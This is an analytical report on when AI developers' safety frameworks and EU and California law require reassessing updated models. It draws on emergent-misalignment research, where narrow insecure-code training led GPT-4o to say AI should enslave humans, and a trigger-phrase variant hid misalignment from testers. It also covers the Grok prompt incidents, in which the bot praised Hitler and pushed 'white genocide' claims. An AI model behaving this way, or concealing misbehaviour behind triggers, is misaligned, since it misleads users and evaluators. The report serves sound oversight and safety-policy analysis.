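The clearest evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour comes from deliberate experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. This is very little training for a model like GPT-4o, and all of it concerns programming. On eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving advice that could injure the person asking. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect also appeared in other models, though the rate was only about 5% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

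The control experiments matter most for anyone deciding what to retest. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the requests were rewritten so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The two insecure datasets were the same size and taught the same programming, and differed only in whether the assistant was doing something underhand. Someone who counted the examples, or even read the answers without the requests, could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

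In a further experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. Afterwards it was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

Later work reproduced the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a separate honesty test, fell much less, from 56.3% to 46.2%, so a company relying on MASK would have missed most of the problem.

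The researchers then tried to correct the model by steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to its internal activity as it answers. Honesty rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above where it had started, but more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned. A developer that fixed only the behaviour it was measuring could easily release a model that looked better than the original on one test but was far worse in general.

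In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied what determines where the damage appears. The damage was broad, but it affected some questions much more than others. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. The model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This could eventually help developers choose their tests before they train, but so far it is a research finding about deliberately damaged models.

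These experiments are limited evidence about ordinary updates. The training data was deliberately bad, and a company that reviews its data would hopefully notice 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they showed the effect, and the rate was much lower on a broader set. Even the affected models answered normally most of the time. But the experiments do show that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour in others, so a developer cannot assume that an update to coding skills needs only coding tests.

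### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Changing a model's instructions can have equally broad effects and takes minutes. xAI's Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt for these replies. In a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI said the edit was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

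For several hours, Grok told users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that these statements appeared in answers to unrelated questions. xAI did not name the person responsible or specify the exact change. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the story as real and to bring it up even when the question was unrelated. That would fit what people saw, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot's description of its own instructions is not reliable.

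Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the same edit was the cause.

xAI had offered a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. This time it made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. xAI already had a review process in May, and whoever made the edit had got around it.

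Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI switched off the bot's text replies that afternoon and apologised a few days later. It said the cause was an update to code that ran before the bot's language model and was separate from the model itself. The update, which was live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions, including one not to worry about offending politically correct people and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When the post was extremist, Grok tended to agree with it.

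On 6 July, two days before these posts, xAI had also added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line on 8 July. Many observers blamed this line at the time, but xAI blamed the upstream instructions. Outsiders could not test which was responsible because they could not run the system with either one removed.

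The July incident shows that xAI's promises addressed only part of its problem, though it does not prove that xAI broke them. The new checks were meant to stop an employee from acting without permission, but xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. A reviewer still needs to know what a change will do before approving it, which requires testing the bot on the kinds of posts it will encounter, including extremist ones. Publishing the prompt let people see the line about political incorrectness, but reading it was not enough to know its effect in combination with everything else the model receives. If the monitoring team was in place by then, it did not prevent the bot from publishing harmful posts for most of a day.

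These changes were small, involving only a few sentences of instructions and no new training or version number. They had large effects because the bot processed the instructions before every reply, and they specified what it should bring up or how it should treat whatever the user had written.

### Updates that changed little

Some evidence points the other way, including some from the same Gemini upgrade. ARC-AGI-2 scores more than doubled between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but the results of automated checks for harmful content hardly changed. Google DeepMind reports a difference of at most 0.33 percentage points on any of these checks, and staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that the declines were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. In tests of harmful manipulation, the model's strongest measured effect on people's beliefs was the same as its predecessor's.

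Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, by contrast, scored 16.3 points better than 2.5 Pro on the main text-safety check, meaning it produced fewer violations, but it also refused more harmless requests. So a very large gain in reasoning came with almost no change in one case and a substantial change in the other. Google could not have predicted which to expect from the size of the capability gain or the version number.

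A new model can sometimes do without new tests for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash is less capable and Pro had reached none of the capability thresholds. This is sensible for capabilities, since a weaker model very probably lacks any dangerous ability that the stronger one lacks. The inference does not extend to behaviour, because a less capable model can be more willing to help with a harmful request. Google did test Flash separately for content safety.

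A more general argument for testing less often is that capability grows smoothly. Researchers have found that performance improves in a predictable way as developers add computing power and data to the initial training run. If growth between two rounds of testing is limited, a developer can set an alert threshold some distance below the real one and safely skip the updates in between, which is the reasoning behind Google's "safety buffer". In symbols, suppose that the gap between the thresholds is B, that capability grows by at most r per month, and that the developer tests every T months. Testing at intervals is then safe so long as

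r × T < B

The difficulty is knowing r. Google's RE-Bench averages were 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro in November and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Assuming Google scored all three the same way, the rise looks fairly smooth, and certainly much smoother than on ARC-AGI-2. Yet the gain in the second three months was nearly three times the gain in the first. A buffer based on the earlier rate would have needed a large extra margin to cover the later one.

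The argument is therefore reasonable for broad abilities that a developer measures often, provided that the developer leaves a generous margin and also tests whenever it sees a jump. It is weaker where progress comes from new ways of using a model, because the regular relationship between training and performance does not describe those. It does not apply to behaviour, which can change without any growth in general ability, as Grok's did on the night of 7 July.

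### What predicts risk better than size

For dangerous capabilities, the first thing to check is whether the underlying model has changed, whatever the product is called. If Google had described the February release as a new model in an existing mode, there would have been much less room to argue about whether it needed an assessment. The next thing to check is how close the previous version was to a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro's modest gain in hacking ability mattered more than its very large gain in solving puzzles, because the earlier model had already set off the alert for hacking. It also matters whether the first assessment gave the model as much computing power and tools as good as its users will now have.

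What a change rewards or permits is a better guide to its effect on behaviour than its size. Training that rewards concealment, or an instruction to copy a user's tone, deserves wide testing even if it is a minor part of an update, and so does anything that affects every conversation. A few hundred examples that teach a model to hide its mistakes give a developer reason to retest behaviour outside the task, while the same number that teach a date format do not.

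Developers also need to test changes in combination, since each training change in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial alone. Grok probably needs similar tests, because instructions about tone that were harmless in reply to a polite post were disastrous in reply to an extremist one. A developer can identify some of these risks by reading the change and thinking about who will use the model, but it cannot treat a short list of edits as proof that the old results still hold.

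## What developers' safety frameworks say about updates

Developers' safety frameworks say in advance which updates will require a new risk assessment. The earliest ones called for new tests once training had grown by a set multiple or a set number of months had passed, but later evidence showed that an update's size is a poor guide to whether it needs reassessment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the multiples with judgements about whether a change is "significant" or "material". The newer wording can cover more kinds of update, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a company has followed it.

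### Multiples of compute and months of fine-tuning

The early triggers used a quantity called effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in training methods. If computing power grows by a factor C and the methods become A times as efficient, effective compute grows by

E = C × A

A developer that triples its computing power and also finds methods three times as efficient has increased effective compute ninefold.

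Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for new evaluations after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after each sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

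For updates, time limits mattered more than thresholds for computing power. Suppose that each update to a released model uses 2% of the computing power of its original training and brings no improvement in methods. Anthropic's fourfold trigger would be reached only after 150 updates, and the three-month rule would require new tests long before that.

OpenAI's beta had no such calendar rule. But OpenAI promised in it to test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", and the doubling was only one example. This is probably the most demanding trigger any of the three companies has published. Taken literally, it would cover many ordinary post-training updates.

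The beta also had OpenAI run the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards and on one with them. If an update weakened the model's refusals, the score with safeguards could rise even though the model had learned nothing new. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. The criticism is fair, because a test of biological knowledge isn't designed to find ways around a refusal. Still, under the old method, repeating the capability tests after an update also gave some information about the model's refusals.

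### Why Anthropic gave up its three-month rule

The three-month rule lasted just over a year. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lists where it had fallen short in that time. It had finished the latest round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal danger. It adds that the deadline had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

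Anthropic also had no reliable way to know whether the interval between tests was short enough. Its first policy called for a buffer, meaning that the tests had to give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. New tests were due after each fourfold increase, so a sixfold buffer would have left some room for error. But Anthropic found that it could not predict the buffer with any confidence using its techniques.

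Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the three months to six. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept both rules. It required a comprehensive assessment of any new or updated model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment at other times.

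Under this rule, Anthropic compared the new version with the last version it had assessed, even if it had released others since. This is a good feature because a series of small updates counted together.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version doesn't use a multiple of compute to decide when an updated model needs a new assessment. Amazon and Microsoft had each adopted one half of the older approach in their early 2025 frameworks. Amazon promised to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities, and Microsoft promised to run a first round of tests at least every six months to detect progress in fine-tuning and tools.

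### OpenAI's wording on incremental updates

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks of that threshold. In a Safeguards Report, an internal document, OpenAI lists the ways a severe harm could happen, the protections against each, and the evidence that the protections work.

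Two of OpenAI's four examples of what this covers concern changes to existing models. One is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The other is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model it has distilled or fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

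The word "unexpectedly" is odd because it leaves expected large gains out of the example, though the general rule should still cover an update whose gain could take the model over a threshold. The framework is also somewhat circular. OpenAI promises to run its automated capability tests on every covered model, but whether an incremental update is covered depends on how much its capability has increased. Someone has to estimate the gain before the tests that would measure it properly become compulsory, and the framework includes little guidance on how to do this.

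The footnote probably matters less than it did in 2025, because it helps only models derived from one below "High". OpenAI has since placed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the "High" class for biology. When it updates such a model, a Safeguards Report should already address the "High" risks, so the main remaining question is whether the updated model could reach "Critical". On that reading, a moderate gain in biological knowledge need not prompt a new review. OpenAI nevertheless reran its biology tests when it updated Sol in August 2026, so it may test more than the framework's wording requires.

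OpenAI removed the doubling trigger between the two versions, but its list of changes does not mention the removal. The company does write that advances in reasoning let it add capabilities with less training than before and release better models more often. Both developments make a trigger based on training compute less useful.

OpenAI followed with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

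For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's main trigger for a risk assessment is having reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". The company then carries out the assessment and records the results in an updated Model Report. Its examples of triggers include a material change in capability through further post-training, and a new use of the model or a new connection to OpenAI's other systems that materially increases risk. This is broader than the 2025 wording because it covers changes that make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

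OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It lists three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception brings back the focus on capability, because it would exempt a model whose behaviour had worsened unless someone had already noticed the change and used the main trigger. The second depends on a plan for a new model, and OpenAI does not say what happens if that model is late.

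OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, to see whether the model needs more safeguards or its report needs updating. This is the closest either OpenAI document comes to describing routine testing of updates, but OpenAI doesn't commit to running these tests.

A less prominent provision in OpenAI's framework could be more useful. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. By listing these conditions at the first assessment, staff in effect set that model's triggers for a new assessment before anyone has an update to defend.

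### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It graded persuasion by comparing a model's output with human efforts. A model whose output was as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece was a "medium" risk, and one that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest was "critical".

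OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in version 2 because, it said, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It chose to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. It said it would keep studying how its models affect people's emotional well-being.

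Later the same month, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The removed category would probably not have stopped it, because the category measured a model's power to change people's beliefs, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with beliefs they already hold. But removing the category left the framework with no tracked risk concerning a model's influence on its own users. After that, a change in how a model treated people could reopen the assessment only if it also affected weapons, hacking or AI research, or the safeguards against their misuse.

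OpenAI brought part of the subject back in 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation", by which it mainly means influence operations and election interference. It calls its approach exploratory and has not set tiers of increasing danger for this risk, as it has for its others. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. An update that made a model more manipulative would therefore still not require a fixed test before launch.

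### Google's two-part test

Of the three frameworks, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the most detailed procedure for updates. Google carries out a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of the same model needs another one only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

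Google applies the first part by running "material capability change assessments" on checkpoints (saved versions of a model) when a round of post-training ends. Staff look at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second part, they may run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities to confirm that the model is still below Google's thresholds.

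This largely avoids the circularity in OpenAI's wording, because Google runs a lighter check when a training run finishes and uses the result to decide whether to run a full assessment. Google also compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so the comparison captures the combined gains from a series of small updates. Some public versions could still go unchecked, since "various checkpoints" need not include every version that Google releases.

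The second part gives Google considerable discretion. This can avoid wasteful testing, since a model can get much better at abstract puzzles without becoming any more able to help with a weapon. But it also requires Google to judge dangerous capabilities before fully testing them. General benchmarks are a reasonable guide to those capabilities if abilities improve together, but they are poor at revealing a narrow improvement in something they don't cover.

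How an update is assessed also depends on what counts as the same model. In a glossary it added in April 2026, Google treats two versions as one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and it rightly ignores the product name. But developers can add a lot of capability after that run. Under this definition, even a greatly improved version goes through the two-part test, while a new model automatically gets a full assessment.

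Google does have a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, though it too calls this exploratory. A model would reach the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. An update that made Gemini flatter its users could be relevant to this threshold, but only if someone had first classed the change as an increase in performance.

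### Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has timed its risk assessments mainly by the calendar. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July, it publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. The report gives test results for capabilities and behaviour, describes the safeguards and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. Unlike system cards, these reports do not accompany each release.

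Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. If an upgrade made its smallest model far more capable, but still slightly less capable than a larger model it had already analysed, the update could wait for the next report. Like Google's use of Gemini 3 Pro's results for the weaker Flash, this approach makes sense for dangerous knowledge but less sense for behaviour.

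An Anthropic Risk Report describes the company's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. An update released just after the cutoff could therefore be in use for about seven months before a report had to cover it. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping, so a report may discuss an update alongside its predecessor if the company considers the two similar.

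These scheduled reports are thorough. The *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August has more than 60 pages on the possibility that Anthropic's models might act against human interests in high-stakes settings. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is also a limitation of reviewing models on a timetable.

Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). If Anthropic keeps updating the models it already sells, its rules for updates will matter more during the pause.

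### Three changes under each framework

Suppose a company makes three changes to a released model. It retrains the model to be warmer and more encouraging, without improving its performance on any task. It further post-trains the model, which makes it much better at programming. And it adds a system prompt instruction to match the user's tone.

| Framework | Warmer personality | Better coding | New system prompt |
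|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Not covered unless it undermines the safeguards | Covered if the gain could plausibly reach a new threshold | Not covered unless it significantly changes how the model is deployed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Lighter tests possible | Reassessment if the gain materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Reassessment only if it undermines that case |
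| Google, version 3.1 | Check for capability gains, which probably finds none | The same check, then a full assessment if both parts of the test are met | No check promised |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Counts towards the six months | Full assessment if the gain is equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, otherwise counts towards the six months | At most counts towards the six months |
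| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Next Risk Report | Analysis on release if significantly more capable than every model already analysed, otherwise next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, if it noticeably changes the safeguards |

The frameworks deal best with the coding update. Programming skill bears directly on hacking and on automated AI research, which all three companies track, and standard benchmarks measure it well. Still, a large gain may change nothing if the old model was far below the thresholds for hacking, while a modest gain could matter if it was just below one. In the second case, OpenAI's general rule about a "plausible chance" would serve better than its example about unexpected gains.

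The personality update is more likely to go unexamined. Google would probably look at it, because it comes from a round of post-training, but would be checking for new capabilities. Anthropic's reports cover behaviour, but its policy is about catastrophic risks such as sabotage by the model, so a tendency to praise bad ideas would matter only as a sign of a more serious problem. The strongest reason to apply these frameworks to a personality update is that the training might also have weakened the model's refusals. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but someone would first have to produce that evidence.

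None of the frameworks clearly requires developers to test a new prompt before launch. Yet in July 2025, one of the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler was to match the tone of other people's posts. A company could reply that its safety framework exists to prevent mass-casualty attacks, and that its ordinary product tests should catch a chatbot that insults people. That division is reasonable if a failed product test can stop a launch. However, it also allows a company to say truthfully that a plainly harmful update did not trigger its safety framework.

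### Who decides, and what the public learns

At OpenAI, doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose chair makes its final decisions. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members and chair, usually for a year at a time. Leadership can also act without the group, but a board committee oversees leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI does not name anyone who must refer a doubtful update to the group, so a product team that has no doubts about an update will probably not refer it.

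At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The trust can ask for an outside review, and the policy requires one if a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out a lot of important information. Google assigns such decisions to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't say who sits on it.

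The companies also differ in what they publish. OpenAI promises to release its test results and its reasons for "major deployments", a phrase that leaves out many updates. Google says only that it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It usually publishes model cards, but its framework doesn't commit it to publishing its checks for capability changes. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and says where it has removed something. It also gives the complete text to at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version was misleading.

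None of the frameworks commits its developer to publishing a decision that an update did not need a new assessment. These decisions are probably the most common under any framework and the hardest for outsiders to check. When Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, the public learned the company's reasoning only because people complained.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

One criticism of the current wording is that developers decide for themselves whether an update triggers a new assessment. The people who judge whether a gain is "material" work for a company that loses time and money if they decide it is. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February rewrite, observes that the Risk Reports still largely rely on self-reporting. The judgements are also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for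 automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic reached that conclusion after a full evaluation, whereas developers have less evidence when they decide whether an update needs one.

The companies can reply that the numbers tracked risk badly. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with far less training compute, and a little training on insecure code led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. A multiple of compute would have missed both GPT-5's efficiency and GPT-4o's misalignment. The numbers were also less objective than they looked. To calculate effective compute, a developer has to estimate how much more efficient its methods have become, and Anthropic found that even its definition of a three-month interval was ambiguous.

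This is a good argument against multiples of compute and a weaker one against dates. Anthropic's three-day delay was trivial, but the company could identify it and had to explain it because the policy contained a deadline. It is hard to imagine a company admitting a similar lapse under a standard like "significantly more capable". Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept some of this, since both have kept a calendar rule alongside their judgements. Anthropic's rule is firmer because the company has to publish something within six months even if it thinks nothing has changed. OpenAI has to make a decision every six months, but under the first exception it can decide to do nothing if it judges that capabilities have not materially changed.

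GovAI argues, in favour of the looser wording, that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. Anthropic has been fairly open about such difficulties. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But flexible rules are easier to trust when someone outside the company checks how it uses them. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers only procedure, so it could establish whether a Risk Report came out on time but would not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave an update for the next report.

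## What the law requires when a model is modified

Some of the wording in the companies' frameworks comes from legal texts. For example, OpenAI's promise to reassess a model if something materially undermines the basis for accepting its risks closely follows a European code of practice. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and California's law on frontier models since January 2026. The EU rules can require a developer to finish a full risk assessment before releasing an update, while California's law mainly requires the developer to publish a report by the time of release.

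### Assessments and deadlines in the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, large-scale harms that come from these models' abilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). A company can show that it complies by signing and following a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code's part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

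Companies that sign describe each assessment in a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

| Situation | What the developer has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a model | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release |
| A trigger point that the developer has chosen | Lighter tests | At that point |
| A deliberate change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks | Full assessment and updated report | Before users get the change |
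| Any other development that materially undermines those reasons | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time of learning about it |
| Six months since the last report on one of the company's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report, unless an exception applies | At least every six months |
| The company approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days, with a possible delay of up to 15 if the company sends an interim report |

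In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The developer can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds, so an update that affects only hacking ability may not require new biology tests. Even so, four working weeks is a long time for a product like chat-latest, which OpenAI updated about every six weeks in 2026. A company can probably keep up that pace only if most updates do not need a full assessment.

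Whether an update needs one depends on the reasons the developer gave for accepting the model's risks. It has to reassess if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined them. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (such as the tools it can use), whether from post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of answering
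- a material change in how people use the model or which products contain it
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence, or better testing methods, suggesting that the old assessment was wrong

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the rule as requiring the full process before a significant update. That is a fair guide, but a small edit that weakens a model's refusals could require a full assessment, while a large gain in solving puzzles might not. Testing for a change's effect on risk is better than using a multiple of training compute, because the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effects.

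The test's main weakness is that the developer still applies it. The Code limits this discretion in two ways. In each Model Report, the developer has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold, and if one occurs, it is a ground for updating the report. The developer also has to keep a record of key decisions in its risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request. That record probably includes decisions that a model update needed no new assessment, which companies don't commit to publishing.

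The AI Office does not approve updates in advance. If a developer approves its revised report on the day of a launch, people in Europe could be using the new version for a week before the AI Office can read the report. The public may see even less, because the developer has to publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

For smaller updates, the lighter tests matter more. Each developer sets trigger points for them in its safety framework, based on factors such as elapsed time, training compute or wider access for users, and has to justify its choices. Automated tests are enough, but if the results are worrying, the developer has to investigate further or carry out a full assessment. This is sensible because the lighter tests help the developer decide whether more demanding ones are needed.

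OpenAI's public framework is weaker than the Code in two places. Signatories commit to running the lighter tests throughout a model's life, but OpenAI says only that it may run them. The Code's six-monthly exception for unchanged models requires that capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's depends only on capabilities. OpenAI describes the public document as a summary, so the version it gave the AI Office may follow the Code more closely.

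### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can avoid some of this work by comparing a model with a safe reference model. The reference model must have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer also has to know it in detail and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each risk, the model under review then has to meet three conditions:

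- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can ignore negligible differences, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

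A model that meets these conditions for every risk does not need six-monthly updates, outside evaluators or a published summary. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

OpenAI's October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna might qualify. OpenAI kept the model in the same capability classes, so it was probably no better at anything dangerous. But it made more factual errors, and the Code lists a tendency to produce misinformation among the possible sources of systemic risk. OpenAI would therefore need to consider whether the extra errors could materially increase, for example, the risk of a biological attack, though they very probably could not.

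The exception is less reliable for behaviour than for capability. A developer has to run benchmarks to show that a model is no more capable, but for behaviour it need only be unaware of any relevant difference. A developer that does little behavioural testing is therefore less likely to find a difference that would rule out the exception.

### Changes by the developer and by other companies

The duties also depend on who modifies the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same life cycle. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), states more bluntly that later training by the original developer never creates a new model. The Commission's guidelines do not bind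 companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

An update never counts as a new model, but the developer's duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout the model's life. The duty therefore covers updated versions, whether or not the company gives them new names.

The life-cycle rule helps developers whose models were on the European market before 2 August 2025. These models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline to their whole life cycle. If a company keeps improving a model it first released in spring 2025, each new version seems to get the same deadline, even if it is much more capable than the original.

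Another company that modifies the model, perhaps by fine-tuning it for legal work, takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission compares the compute used for the modification, M, with the compute used to train the original model, T. The company becomes responsible if

M > T / 3

Suppose the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is then a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company that used 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning would be 200 times below it. If the company did not know the original training compute and could not estimate it, it would use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is only a sixth of the true threshold, so a company planning a very large modification would have good reason to find out the original training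 compute.

A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on all the duties for such models. If it crosses the threshold with any other model, it has to document only its own modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that developers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which takes a minute fraction of the compute needed to build a model like that. A company that did the same by accident would stay far below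 the threshold.

The law takes some account of small modifications, because under the Code the original developer has to test whether its safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The developer may also be responsible when customers fine-tune a model through its API, because it usually keeps control of the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and it says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

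### California's "substantially modified" models

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its most demanding duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

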